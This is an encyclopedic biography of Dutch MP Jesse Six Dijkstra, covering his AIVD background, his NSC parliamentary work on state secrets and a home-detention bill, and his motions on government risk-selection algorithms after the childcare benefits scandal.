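# Jesse Six Dijkstra: career and parliamentary work on digital affairs

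## His career from university to his departure from parliament

Jesse Six Dijkstra is a Dutch politician who sat in the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, from 6 December 2023 to 11 November 2025. He belonged to Nieuw Sociaal Contract (NSC), a party that won 20 of the 150 seats in 2023 and none in 2025. As its spokesperson on digital affairs, he worked on artificial intelligence, the Dutch state's reliance on foreign technology companies, and the computer models that government bodies use to select people for checks. He also covered national security, a field he knew from working at the General Intelligence and Security Service (AIVD).

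### From Utrecht to the AIVD

Jesse Six Dijkstra was born on 23 September 1994 in Dordrecht, a city near Rotterdam, according to his official profile, the House of Representatives' *Jesse Six Dijkstra*. He studied artificial intelligence at Utrecht University and then worked at the AIVD as a researcher and policy advisor, according to PublicSpaces' *Jesse Six Dijkstra*, a speaker's biography for a 2024 conference. Curaçao Chronicle's *Jesse Six Dijkstra Poised to Lead Dutch Parliamentary Committee on Kingdom Relations* (2025) describes him as a former AIVD cybersecurity expert.

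The AIVD answers to the Minister of the Interior. It investigates espionage, terrorism and other threats to the state, but cannot arrest anyone. Its digital work consists of tracking foreign states that break into Dutch networks and advising the government on how to protect classified information. Neither description of his job shows which of these Six Dijkstra worked on. The law binds the service's staff to secrecy, so one would expect to find little more than a job title and a field in public.

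Before joining NSC, he was active in the youth wing of the ChristenUnie, according to the Curaçao Chronicle. The ChristenUnie is a small Protestant party that is conservative on medical ethics and fairly left-leaning on social policy. After he joined NSC, he and ChristenUnie MP Don Ceder co-signed a motion on age checks for websites and wrote a policy paper on children's rights online.

### Nieuw Sociaal Contract and the childcare benefits scandal

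Pieter Omtzigt founded NSC in August 2023, three months before the election. He had sat in the House for the Christian Democrats for most of the time between 2003 and 2021, and much of his reputation came from helping to expose the childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*).

The Dutch state pays parents a share of their childcare costs in advance and settles the exact amount afterwards. For years the benefits office of the Tax Administration treated small defects, such as a missing document or an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution, as grounds for reclaiming a whole year's benefit. Parents ended up with debts of tens of thousands of euros. The office labelled many of them as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which shut them out of the ordinary instalment plans. These practices affected tens of thousands of families.

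From 2013 the office used a model to give applications a risk score, and staff examined the high-scoring ones by hand. This is an example of algorithmic risk selection, in which an authority uses a computer model or fixed rules to choose which people or cases to check. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), the Dutch privacy regulator, concluded that the office's use of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory.

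How much of the damage to blame on the model is debatable. Officials, not the model, reclaimed the money, using a harsh reading of the law that the highest administrative court upheld until 2019. But the model helped determine which parents were subjected to that reading, and parents had no practical way of finding out why the office had picked their files. A parliamentary committee published its report on the affair, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's third cabinet resigned over the affair the following month.

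Omtzigt and the Socialist MP Renske Leijten had spent years getting the facts from ministries that answered late or incompletely. The party he then built made good administration one of its main themes. This included government data use, because the scandal had shown what could happen to citizens when an authority scored them by criteria that neither they nor parliament could see. The party's candidate list also reflected this history, with Sandra Palmen in fifth place. As a lawyer at the Tax Administration, she had warned in a 2017 memo that the office was wronging parents.

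Six Dijkstra was ninth of 44 candidates on his party's list (Staatscourant's *Kandidatenlijsten verkiezing van de leden van de Tweede Kamer der Staten-Generaal* (2023)). Dutch voters choose one candidate on one party's list. The party's total vote determines how many seats it gets, and these go to its candidates in list order, except that anyone with enough personal votes (roughly 17,400 in 2023) moves to the front. Six Dijkstra received 1,658 personal votes, so he was elected as most Dutch MPs are, through his place on the list, after his party won 20 seats. He took his seat on 6 December 2023, aged 29.

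After half a year of negotiations, NSC joined a coalition in July 2024 with the radical-right PVV, the liberal-conservative VVD and the farmers' party BBB. Dick Schoof, a civil servant who had led the AIVD and other bodies, became prime minister. Judith Uitermark of NSC became interior minister, responsible for the AIVD. Six Dijkstra was now a coalition MP whose job included overseeing a minister from his own party. According to the Curaçao Chronicle, his portfolio by January 2025 covered digitisation, the information society, the digital economy, national security and criminal justice.

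The coalition lasted eleven months, until the PVV left over asylum policy in June 2025. The previous cabinet had been a caretaker until July 2024, and Schoof's cabinet became one when the PVV left, so for about half of his 23 months in the House Six Dijkstra was dealing with ministers who had already resigned. A caretaker cabinet handles current business and tends to leave contested new policy to its successor, which limits what even a well-supported proposal can achieve.

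### What an MP can do, and with what force

A Dutch MP can put pressure on a minister in several ways, which differ in how much support they need and what they oblige the government to do.

A single MP can submit written questions without other members' support, and the minister should reply within three weeks, though ministers often ask for more time. The constitution obliges ministers to give MPs the information they ask for unless this conflicts with the interest of the state, so they have to answer, but the questions don't oblige them to do anything more. In June 2024 Six Dijkstra asked about a news report that a lawyer wanted Schoof to testify in the case of an employee of the National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security (NCTV), which Schoof had also once led. The House forwarded the questions on 19 June, and the Minister of Justice and Security replied nine days later in *Antwoorden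 Kamervragen over het bericht ‘Advocaat vraagt om getuigenis van Dick Schoof’* (Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, 2024). Schoof became prime minister the week after, with NSC in his coalition. An MP can evidently ask written questions about someone his own party is about to put in office.

A motion is a short text, put to a vote, in which the House asks something of the government. An adopted motion is not legally binding, but a minister who declines to carry it out has to explain that to a majority which can, in the extreme case, withdraw its confidence. In practice ministers carry out many motions, reinterpret some and are slow to act on others. On 3 April 2025, in a debate about how the NCTV and the police had handled sensitive information, Six Dijkstra and Songül Mutluer of GroenLinks-PvdA, the joint group of the Greens and Labour, each submitted a motion. The government's letter on carrying out the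 two, NCTV's *Uitvoering moties Six Dijkstra (Kamerstuk 36600 VI-134) en Mutluer (Kamerstuk 36600 VI-135)* (2025), is dated 10 November 2025, seven months after the debate and one day before Six Dijkstra left the House.

Much of the follow-up happens in committee debates, where the MPs who specialise in a subject question the responsible minister or state secretary (a junior minister). The MPs can get a commitment, which is a minister's promise to do or report something, and the House's staff keep track of these commitments. MPs can't put motions to the vote in committee, so an MP who wants a vote has to ask for a short debate in the full House afterwards.

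Six Dijkstra and Ceder wrote a motion asking for a legal guarantee of reliable, privacy-friendly age verification for online gambling and pornography. In a committee debate on 19 December 2024, the government made a commitment about how it would carry out the motion, and on 19 February 2025 the state secretary for digitalisation sent a letter to honour that commitment. The letter was on the committee's agenda on 2 October 2025, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2025). By then the cabinet had fallen and another state secretary, Eddie van Marum, was responsible for the subject. Nine months after the commitment, the House was still discussing how the government would carry out the motion.

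An initiative memorandum (*initiatiefnota*) is a paper in which one or more MPs set out a whole policy instead of a single request. The government responds in writing and a committee debates it, which can lead to motions, but the memorandum does not change the law. MPs may also write bills, which become binding once both chambers have passed them and the government has signed them, but a bill takes far more work and usually years. Six Dijkstra put his name to two memoranda, numbered close together in the parliamentary record. *Initiatiefnota van de leden Six Dijkstra en Omtzigt over centraal toezicht* is about a central supervisor for state secrets and takes a theft of secret documents as its starting point. The other, written with Ceder, is about children's rights online.

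In 2026 the Committee for Digital Affairs sent Ceder and Six Dijkstra a list of questions about their memorandum (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen*, 2026), although Six Dijkstra was no longer an MP. It asked how their proposed national trial of age verification would differ from a study that TNO, a Dutch research institute, was due to finish that year. It also asked how villages and shrinking regions could pay for the physical meeting places that the memorandum proposed for young people, when local clubs and libraries were already short of money. The committee was asking the two how their proposals would work in practice, which suggests that it was still considering them.

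Six Dijkstra also served as a rapporteur, a committee member appointed to study a subject, such as a European bill, and report back. A rapporteur acts for the whole committee and has to set party positions aside. Rapporteurs can't instruct ministers, but their preparation gives colleagues of all parties the same facts, and often the same list of points to raise, before a debate. The work suited Six Dijkstra, who was a specialist in a small group of generalists.

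### The party's fall and his departure

By the summer of 2025 NSC, which had entered the House in 2023, was polling at a single seat. Omtzigt had taken a long medical leave for burnout and then left national politics, NL Times reported. His successor, Nicolien van Vroonhoven, announced that she would not lead the party into another election, and Eddy van Hijum, who had been Minister of Social Affairs, became the lead candidate. NSC also left what remained of the coalition in a dispute over sanctions against Israel for the war in Gaza. The entry *2025 Dutch general election* dates that exit to 23 August.

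Six Dijkstra was not a candidate in the election of 29 October 2025, in which NSC lost all its seats, so he would have left the House in November regardless of the result. Gemeente Den Haag's *Overzicht definitieve kandidatenlijsten* (2025) lists 32 NSC candidates for The Hague, and he is not among them. He did not stand elsewhere in the country either, because the party filed the same list in all twenty electoral districts, according to the official record of the election in the Staatscourant (2025).

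Like Six Dijkstra, most of the first ten people on NSC's 2023 list did not stand for the party again. The exceptions were Van Hijum, Uitermark and the housing spokesperson Merlien Welzijn. Agnes Joseph, who had been one place above Six Dijkstra in 2023, was eighth on BBB's list.

On 11 November the president of the House, Martin Bosma of the PVV, said goodbye to seventy departing members one by one. He called Six Dijkstra NSC's head of digital affairs and said that Six Dijkstra saw digitalisation as fundamentally political, not merely technical. Six Dijkstra had often argued this in his committee, Bosma added, and had made his colleagues think (Bosma, 2025, *Toespraak Voorzitter Bij het afscheid van zeventig Kamerleden*). Treating a benefits office's risk model as political, for example, means that a minister has to defend its indicators to MPs instead of leaving civil servants and suppliers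 to settle them among themselves.

Bosma praised almost everybody that afternoon, so his praise is weak evidence of Six Dijkstra's influence. It is better evidence of his reputation, because Bosma based his remarks on what members had worked on, and he singled out a conviction of Six Dijkstra's where others got an anecdote about wet wipes or fat bikes. He also recalled that Six Dijkstra's maiden speech had contained a poem by Goethe, and recited its last three lines, which say that self-restraint is the mark of a master and that only law can give freedom. Bosma remarked that Six Dijkstra was young, certainly for a former MP, and that the House would hear much more of him. Barbara Kathmann, who spoke on digital affairs for the opposition party GroenLinks-PvdA, gave him some extra applause.

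## Committee work, national security and criminal justice

Six Dijkstra was a member of the committees for Digital Affairs, the Interior, and Justice and Security, and of a committee that advised on building work. He was also a substitute member for Economic Affairs, replacing his party colleague Merlien Welzijn, according to the Tweede Kamer's record of the appointment. His three main committees matched his work as spokesperson and covered the AIVD, the police, the prisons and the counterterrorism coordinator NCTV.

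Few MPs followed digital affairs closely. Only four attended the committee's debate on government information security on 12 September 2024. Barbara Kathmann chaired it, and Six Dijkstra took over as chair when it was her turn to speak.

In January 2025 the Curaçao Chronicle expected Six Dijkstra to become chair of the Committee for Kingdom Relations, which deals with the Caribbean parts of the Kingdom. He would have succeeded Femke Zeedijk of NSC, who had left the House in November. The newspaper added that his résumé showed no experience with the islands. It is doubtful whether he got the post, which is missing from the list of his committees. By September 2025 the chair was Olger van Dijk, another NSC MP, who opened a meeting of the Kingdom's parliaments in The Hague that month (Eerste Kamer, 2025).

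The Goethe poem that Bosma recalled from Six Dijkstra's maiden speech is the sonnet *Natur und Kunst*, written around 1800. Goethe argues in it that artists who submit to discipline end up freer than those who follow every impulse. Bosma did not repeat how Six Dijkstra had used the poem in his argument, but its closing line about law fits Six Dijkstra's later work, because he spent much of his time on cases where officials or their computers applied rules that parliament had never seen.

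### A checklist for bills that computers will carry out

Six Dijkstra and Kathmann were the rapporteurs on the digital rule of law for the Digital Affairs committee (Commissie Digitale Zaken). In June 2025 they produced the committee's *Digitale toets*, a checklist of ten questions for MPs considering a bill.

The problem they had in mind arises after the House has voted. Before a computer can apply a law, somebody has to turn its text into if-then rules, and a programmer has to turn those rules into code. Both steps can involve far-reaching choices. For example, a law may refer to a "reasonable period", but the software needs a number of days. Parliament often has no way to judge, approve or change these choices.

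An MP can recognise such a bill by what it regulates and whom it affects. If it gives citizens rights or duties on which the government must take a decision, and the group is large, some form of digital processing is almost unavoidable. The same goes for bills in fields where automated decisions are already common, such as social security, tax and planning law. The MP should then ask:

1. How do the bodies that will carry out the law judge the opportunities and risks of doing so digitally?
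2. Have officials already translated the bill into if-then rules, and has anyone tested the code?
3. Does the law leave room for judgement, and if so, can outsiders trace how the implementing body turns that room into rules for concrete cases?
4. Is it clear which data the body may use, and are those data always sound?
5. Will the code be public, and do civil servants have access to it and understand it?
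6. Can citizens contact the government by non-digital means?
7. Does the government know what happens to citizens, especially vulnerable ones, when the system fails?
8. Will the right people get a warning in time if the system malfunctions or has unintended results, and can they correct errors or set the system aside?
9. Do the supervisors have enough powers, staff, equipment and technical knowledge?
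10. When will the government evaluate the digital side of the law, and by what standard?

In a hypothetical bill, the government proposes a heating allowance of €600 a year for low-income households with "unreasonably high" energy costs. Hundreds of thousands of households will apply, and an authority must decide each claim, so a computer will handle most of them.

"Unreasonably high" leaves room for judgement, and an MP would ask who decides what it means. Suppose the benefits office sets the limit at 10% of income. A household with a €20,000 income and a €2,010 energy bill gets the allowance, while the neighbours, with the same income and a €1,990 bill, get nothing. That may be a sensible limit, but the House never voted on it, and if the office doesn't publish it, the neighbours can't find out why they didn't get the allowance.

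The MP might ask about data and learn that the office takes incomes from last year's tax returns, so someone who lost a job in March still looks too well off. The software might also read only gas and electricity contracts and reject everyone who heats with oil. The MP could then ask whether anyone at the office would notice a cluster of refusals in one rural district, and whether an official could grant the allowance by hand. The rapporteurs insisted that human contact must be able to lead to a different decision, so a helpline whose staff can only explain the law would not be enough.

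The checklist does not bind ministers, and several of its questions are easy to answer with a reassuring yes. It is more useful where Six Dijkstra and Kathmann refer MPs to documents that they can ask to see. Implementing bodies already assess whether they can carry out a bill, and the Council of State, which advises on bills, has had a framework for assessing their digital aspects since 2021. An MP who knows this can notice when somebody has skipped one of these assessments. The two rapporteurs hardly needed the list themselves, but wrote it for the whole House because a benefits bill, for example, normally goes to specialists in social affairs rather than digital affairs.

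### Revising the intelligence law

Kathmann and Six Dijkstra were also the Interior committee's rapporteurs on revising the Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017, which governs the AIVD and its military counterpart, the MIVD. Critics nicknamed the act the *Sleepwet*, or dragnet act, because it allows the services to collect data on a large scale. More people voted against it than for it in a 2018 advisory referendum.

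On 30 September 2024 the rapporteurs received a fact sheet that parliament had requested from Rowin Jansen, a lecturer in jurisprudence, and Bart Jacobs, a professor of security and privacy. Radboud University's *Rowin Jansen and Bart Jacobs advise Parliament on revision* summarises the main points. The services did not seem to lack any essential powers, so the revision would mostly be about safeguards. Jansen and Jacobs wanted it to focus on AI and automated data analysis, because modern services search large datasets and communication streams with software rather than by hand.

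Jansen and Jacobs also advised putting as much of the supervision of the services as possible under one specialised body with binding powers to intervene. Currently, one body reviews the use of the most intrusive powers in advance, and another checks what the services do with them. The change would require a new procedure at the Council of State and would shift the emphasis from prior approval to real-time supervision.

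A good argument for this is that somebody who approves a single phone tap knows roughly what it will involve, but nobody can say in advance which people a system will single out once it combines datasets. The drawback is that a supervisor who steps in during an operation does so after the services have started looking at people's data. Real-time supervision therefore protects citizens only if the supervisor can follow the software closely and stop it quickly, which takes technical staff as well as legal powers. Jansen and Jacobs also warned against making an already highly complex law more convoluted. Merging supervisors would help avoid this, but new rules for AI would make the law more complex.

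### State secrets at the NCTV

A lawyer wanted Schoof to testify in the case of a former NCTV analyst suspected of possessing and leaking state secrets. In June 2024, Six Dijkstra questioned the justice minister about the case, mainly about the analyst's superiors, in *Vragen van het lid Six Dijkstra (Nieuw Sociaal Contract)* (2024). He asked whether they had let the analyst store state secrets on his own devices despite the security rules, who had given permission, and whether they had made other special arrangements with him based on trust. He also asked what this meant for the reliability of the NCTV's analyses and threat assessments.

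The minister, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, would not discuss the analyst's working arrangements because she did not want to anticipate the results of the criminal investigation and an audit by the central government's audit service, both still under way. On reliability, she replied that the NCTV prepared its analyses carefully and had people inside and outside the organisation review them. This described the normal procedure, but Six Dijkstra had asked what happened to the analyses if someone had been working around the rules.

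By December the auditors had reported, and he and Songül Mutluer of GroenLinks-PvdA sent about forty follow-up questions to the prime minister and the justice minister. Six Dijkstra and Mutluer (2024), in *Vragen van de leden Six Dijkstra (Nieuw Sociaal Contract) en Mutluer (GroenLinks-PvdA)*, drew on the audit to say that the NCTV's management team had not read internal reports on security, set basic security measures or limited staff to the secrets they needed for their work. They asked how such a culture could have arisen, and how credible the NCTV's warnings about foreign spies were if it had not protected itself against them.

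The MPs also asked how many devices containing state secrets were still missing, how many Dutch citizens' details had reached Moroccan intelligence, and whether Morocco could use those details for blackmail. They asked in how many of these cases the NCTV had obtained the data without a legal basis, and how the government would inform the people affected.

The two MPs also requested every document on the NCTV's security that had gone to the coordinator, the head of the AIVD, the top civil servant at the justice ministry or the minister in the previous ten years. Prime Minister Schoof had held the first three of these posts in succession between 2013 and 2024, so the request covered warnings he might have received himself. The April 2025 debate in which the two MPs submitted their motions was on the same subject.

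### The debate on government information security

Six Dijkstra asked for a more general remedy in the debate of 12 September 2024, between his two sets of questions. He wanted Zsolt Szabó, the new state secretary for digitalisation, who was making his first appearance before the committee, to act on a 2023 report about protecting data of national interest. His priority was the report's recommendation of national supervision similar to that for classified EU and NATO information. He said that nearly all of Europe had arranged such supervision and that the theft at the NCTV showed what was at stake.

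According to the Tweede Kamer's record of the debate, Szabó promised to tell the House in the second quarter of 2025 which of the report's recommendations he would follow. He left supervision of state secrets to the interior minister. He also mistook "NSA", here short for National Security Authority, for the National Security Agency, the American eavesdropping service. By his count, his papers contained 70 abbreviations. Six Dijkstra raised the recommendation again in the December questions, and his memorandum with Omtzigt also dealt with central supervision.

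Another demand was for an overview of the systems in use across the government and how they depend on one another. Szabó told Martijn Buijsse of the VVD that there was no central overview of the software and equipment behind vital services, because each provider had to keep track of its own. The government was already working on a scan for technology from countries that run hacking campaigns against the Netherlands. Six Dijkstra asked whether the same method could give MPs an overview of all government systems. Szabó put off his answer until the second round of the debate.

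Six Dijkstra also asked about Webex, the video-calling service that much of central government used. A German journalist had discovered that outsiders could find out details about government meetings, partly because the meetings' web addresses followed a predictable order, so anyone who had one address could work out the next. Six Dijkstra asked why the security and privacy checks before the introduction of Webex had missed this, or whether the testers had never looked. Szabó said that the supplier had fixed the weaknesses and that others found in a deeper investigation had also been fixed. He postponed his answer about the original checks as well.

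Buijsse, a coalition partner of Six Dijkstra, wanted to phase out equipment from hostile countries and cited Chinese malware that the MIVD had found on a military network. Six Dijkstra replied that, as far as he knew, the vulnerable equipment in that case was American, so a ban on Chinese products would not have kept the spies out. He still had concerns about foreign suppliers, and asked how much weight the government should give to Dutch digital autonomy when it buys communication tools.

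### Home detention instead of short prison sentences

In criminal justice he went beyond questions and motions, co-sponsoring a bill with Joost Sneller of the liberal party D66 and Derk Boswijk of the Christian Democratic CDA. According to their *Memorie van toelichting* (Sneller, Six Dijkstra and Boswijk, 2025), they wanted judges to be able to impose electronic detention as a sentence in its own right, and to make more use of community service.

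An adult with this sentence would wear an ankle tag and stay at a fixed address, usually at home or in a shelter. They could go out for one hour a day, for example to shop or exercise. A judge could also require them to go to work or school at set times, follow a treatment programme or stay away from certain people. They could not use alcohol or drugs. The maximum community service sentence would rise from 240 to 360 hours, and offenders could spend some of those hours on addiction treatment or on repairing the harm they had done.

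The case for the bill starts with the fact that about half of prisoners are inside for less than a month and about 70% for less than three months. The RSJ (2024), a council that advises on criminal justice and youth protection, wrote to the sponsors that such short sentences achieve little and leave hardly any time to work on a prisoner's behaviour. Prisoners can still lose a job or a home, which makes reoffending more likely. People on home detention can keep both, and the prison service can use its scarce cells for more serious offenders.

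The Council of State (Raad van State, 2026) agreed in its advice of 17 December 2025 that the bill could make punishment fairer and more effective. It objected mainly to the bill's effects on life inside the home. The authorities would gather a fairly complete picture of the convicted person and anyone living with them, and prison service staff could enter without the convicted person's consent. The council also wanted judges to decide case by case whether to ban alcohol and drugs, because a blanket ban could exclude, for instance, somebody who uses medicinal cannabis.

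Another risk is that judges might impose the sentence on people who would otherwise have received something lighter, such as community service, so that more people would lose their freedom without any relief for the prisons. Judges might also choose it more readily for defendants with a stable home and still send those without one to prison. The option of a shelter helps only if places are available. Staffing is also a problem, since the probation service already has to turn down some requests for reports on defendants.

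When the sponsors replied on 11 June 2026, Six Dijkstra and Boswijk were no longer among them, and Sneller was defending the bill with a new co-sponsor, Straatman. Sneller and Straatman gave up the power to enter homes without consent. Convicted people would instead have a duty to cooperate with visits, and those who refused could in principle expect to go to jail after all. They also added a section on privacy and a clause requiring an evaluation, and dropped a plan to give young offenders more time to complete community service. They kept the general ban on alcohol and drugs, arguing that drinking is incompatible with a sentence that takes away someone's freedom, but agreed that the probation service should do the testing. The amended bill went back to the House.

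## Government algorithms and artificial intelligence

In two committee debates, in April 2024 and January 2025, Six Dijkstra focused on when the government may use a computer to help choose whom it checks. He followed up with two motions, one with Barbara Kathmann, and the House adopted both. In a third debate, also in January 2025, he spoke about generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and about the competition between American and Chinese AI companies.

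### What the law says about automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes on its own if those decisions have legal consequences for them or affect them in a similarly serious way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly agreed, or if a law allows it and protects the person's rights.

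Dutch law allows fully automated decisions for public tasks, except those based on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things like someone's behaviour or finances. A computer can therefore send out speeding fines by itself, but it can't refuse someone a benefit because it rates them as a likely fraudster.

Risk selection seemed to fall outside Article 22, because the computer only picked the cases and an official made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice weakened that argument in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay a loan, and banks used the score to accept or reject loan applications. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. Having a human make the final decision is therefore not enough to avoid Article 22 if that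 human mostly follows the computer.

### The debate of April 2024

The Dutch state's lawyer had studied what the ruling meant for the Tax Administration. On 17 April 2024 Six Dijkstra told the committee that, according to this advice, opaque risk profiles not based on a specific law were very probably illegal. He said that either ministries would have to stop using many algorithms or parliament would have to pass many new laws. He asked how many ministries were affected and when the House would get the list of possibly unlawful algorithms that his party colleague Idsinga had requested.

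He also complained that MPs discussed algorithms only after the algorithms had hurt people. He suggested that the government submit to parliament new, high-impact algorithms that use personal data, as it already does with some regulations, so that MPs could ask for a debate before the government started using them.

Hanneke van der Werf of D66 saw a risk in this because politicians had themselves pushed for a hard line on benefits. She wondered whether it would be better to publish the code and let experts examine it. Six Dijkstra wanted both, and expected MPs to ask for a debate only in critical cases. This doesn't fully answer her concern, since a majority that wants a harsh algorithm could still approve one, though it would have to do so in public.

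In the same speech he warned against too many rules. The government had sent the House a long list of standards for using algorithms, and he expected the next scandal to add more. In his view, the algorithms at the Tax Administration, the benefits agency UWV, the city of Rotterdam and the student finance agency DUO had plainly been unlawful or discriminatory. Often somebody had noticed in time, but the people in charge had carried on. He preferred a few principles, such as obeying the constitution and being open with citizens, together with a Data Protection Authority strong enough to enforce them.

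Stephan van Baarle of DENK, a party that campaigns against discrimination, asked Six Dijkstra whether he wanted to stop writing down the practical steps that prevent it. Six Dijkstra replied that non-discrimination was a basic principle, but that more frameworks would not help if nobody listened to the warnings. He had a point, but the officials who ignored those warnings were also ignoring the constitution. Restating principles would not have stopped them either, so his argument depends on the regulator.

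Harmen Krul of the CDA, by contrast, feared that the ruling would bring fraud detection to a halt by banning even simple rules, such as the one the tax office's computer uses to flag people with low incomes and very high deductions for an official to check. Six Dijkstra agreed that officials could not check everything by hand, and said that the algorithms the government did need should have a firmer legal basis.

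According to the Tweede Kamer's record of the debate, Alexandra van Huffelen, then state secretary for digitalisation, thought the existing rules were sufficient, especially now that the EU had agreed its AI Act. She wanted to wait for the Data Protection Authority's advice on the ruling. In her first round of answers, she did not respond to the idea of submitting algorithms to parliament, so Six Dijkstra raised it again in the second.

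Marnix van Rij, the state secretary for taxation, said that his department processes some 10 million income tax returns automatically, and that many of those the computer picks out contain innocent mistakes. One elderly woman had claimed €4 million in care costs instead of €4,000, and was glad that the tax office rang her. Without a new law, he said, the office would in the extreme case have to choose returns at random. Van Rij was preparing legislation and had also asked the Data Protection Authority for advice.

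Six Dijkstra missed the short follow-up debate on 16 May. Van Oostenbruggen replaced him, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek*, so it was Van Oostenbruggen who criticised a visa algorithm at the foreign ministry on behalf of NSC in that debate.

### The debate of 28 January 2025

Before the next committee debate, the Data Protection Authority advised that risk selection did not need a specific law, as long as there was meaningful human involvement before it had consequences for people and other safeguards were in place. The government concluded that it no longer had to draw up the list Idsinga had asked for.

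Six Dijkstra accepted the regulator's reading and changed his argument accordingly. In 2024 he had said that a legal basis was missing. He now called the GDPR a fairly strong law and said he rarely saw the government meet all its conditions. He pointed out that some risk algorithms being lawful did not make the others lawful. He asked for an overview of every government risk-profiling algorithm that did not meet the conditions, with a deadline for fixing each one.

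His main example was Preselect Recidive, an algorithm the public prosecution service used to estimate whether a young person who had been in contact with the police would reoffend. The result could decide whether they were sent to Halt, a programme that keeps young offenders out of court, or faced a prosecution that might leave them with a criminal record. Six Dijkstra said that the algorithm made many errors and that nobody told the young people it existed. He compared it with *Minority Report*, a 2002 film in which the police arrest people for crimes they have yet to commit, but said that the film's three oracles, unlike the algorithm, were accurate.

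He ended by asking the two state secretaries present what view of human beings lay behind risk selection. He did not object to statistical predictions about groups, but asked whether they really believed that an algorithm could predict what an individual would do. If 30% of young people with a certain profile reoffend, a model can predict that rate exactly without showing which of them will reoffend, so a prosecutor who treats them all as future offenders will be wrong about 70% of them.

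Doğukan Ergin of DENK asked whether the law offered enough protection. Six Dijkstra said it partly did. He was preparing his own bill to set a public standard for risk-profiling algorithms, with a qualitative and a quantitative test. Ergin also asked what "meaningful human involvement" meant, since he could not find a definition in any of the government's papers. Six Dijkstra replied that a person must look at the case before an algorithm can have clear legal consequences for someone, which leaves open how closely that person has to look.

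When Six Dijkstra asked what a new law should add, Ergin proposed a ban on any government algorithm without the proper safeguards. Six Dijkstra hesitated because the government was already failing to comply with existing law. The two agreed to discuss his bill over coffee.

Henk Vermeer of the BBB raised a problem that applies to both approaches, according to the Tweede Kamer's record. He said an official who knows that the computer has flagged somebody may be biased from the start, and asked how anyone could show that the profile had not influenced the decision.

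Zsolt Szabó, Van Huffelen's successor, promised a letter within three weeks explaining how the regulator's advice fitted with the SCHUFA ruling. On 20 February Ergin pointed out that the three weeks had passed. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*, Teun Struycken, the state secretary for legal protection, had taken over the letter and said it would arrive shortly after the recess.

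### Motion 1286 and a fraud check

Six Dijkstra submitted motion 1286 the same day. Six Dijkstra (2025), in *Motie van het lid Six Dijkstra*, took four conditions for lawful risk selection from the Data Protection Authority's letter to the cabinet:

1. The body that uses risk selection investigates the risk of discrimination at regular intervals and deals with it.
2. There is meaningful human involvement.
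3. Being selected does not automatically have other significant consequences.
4. The people concerned can find out well enough that risk selection is taking place.

Suppose a national agency pays an income supplement to 10,000 people, with a higher rate for those who live alone. To find recipients who have not reported a partner, the agency uses a model to score everyone on age, postcode, water use and recent changes of address. It then investigates the 300 people with the highest scores.

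Half of the 300 live in one district with 2,000 of the recipients. Recipients there have a 7.5% chance of being investigated, compared with just under 2% elsewhere. This might be justified if unreported partners were much more common in the district, but the agency can't tell from these investigations alone, because the model selected the people to investigate. It also has to check people at random. If the random checks find unreported partners equally often inside and outside the district, the model is selecting the district's residents more often without good reason. If many of them have a migration background, the agency may well be discriminating even though the model contains no data on ethnicity. It would have to change the model, perhaps by removing the postcode, and test it again at regular intervals. In the January debate, Six Dijkstra had asked for the results of a study on risk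 selection and random samples, which the government had promised to Sandra Palmen the previous April.

An official reviews each of the 300 files before an investigation starts. Her review is hardly meaningful if she has three minutes per file, can't see why the model selected it and approves 298 of them for investigation. She needs enough time and information to disagree with the model's selection, and the authority to drop a case.

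The agency's software also suspends the supplement as soon as it selects someone. This breaks the third condition however careful the official is, because people may miss their rent before she opens the file. The agency's letter calls the investigation "a routine check", so recipients don't know that a model was involved. The agency should tell them, and explain what kind of data the model uses. It could probably withhold some details. Van Huffelen said in 2024 that the tax office could disclose that it used an algorithm without revealing the amount above which it checked a claim.

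The agency has to meet all four conditions, so a better letter would not make up for the suspended payments.

### What the motion asked of the Algorithm Register

Outsiders can apply such a test only if they know the model exists. The Algorithm Register is a public website where government bodies describe the algorithms they use. It listed 345 algorithms from 117 organisations in April 2024 and about 600 algorithms by January 2025. Marieke Koekkoek of Volt, a pro-European party, cited an estimate that the government used 16,000, which would mean the register covered just under 4% of them. Other MPs cited figures of 2% or 5%. Registration was voluntary, although the House had adopted a motion more than three years earlier to make it compulsory.

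The government planned to have all high-risk AI, category A in its guidance, in the register by the end of 2025. Motion 1286 called for every ministry to send the House a plan before the summer for category B as well, which consists of other algorithms with a large impact on people. Category B matters because risk selection doesn't require AI. A simple scoring system based on age and address can lead to someone being inspected just as easily as a complex model can.

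The motion also asked the state secretary for a progress report at the end of 2025, covering both categories and stating whether the algorithms met the legal requirements, including the regulator's reading of Article 22. The request about legal compliance was the most important, since an agency can accurately describe an unlawful algorithm. It was milder than what Six Dijkstra had asked for in January, because the motion didn't require a repair date for each failing algorithm and left the ministries to report on themselves.

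Szabó left the motion to the House's judgment, meaning the government did not oppose it. On 4 March every party except the CDA voted in favour, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2025). The House rejected a blunter motion by Ergin that asked for a list of all algorithms whose selections affected people without meaningful human involvement. Szabó had advised against that motion. NSC supported it, while its three coalition partners voted against.

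The cabinet fell in June, before the ministries' plans were due, and Six Dijkstra had left the House by the time of the year-end report.

### Telling people that an algorithm selected them

Motion 1287, by Kathmann and Six Dijkstra, was a new version of one they had submitted earlier and put on hold. It asked the government always to inform people by letter when a wholly or partly automated risk selection had led to a decision about them. The letter would have to say so clearly and list every way to object or complain. The motion also asked the government to work this out with the Data Protection Authority and report back within three months.

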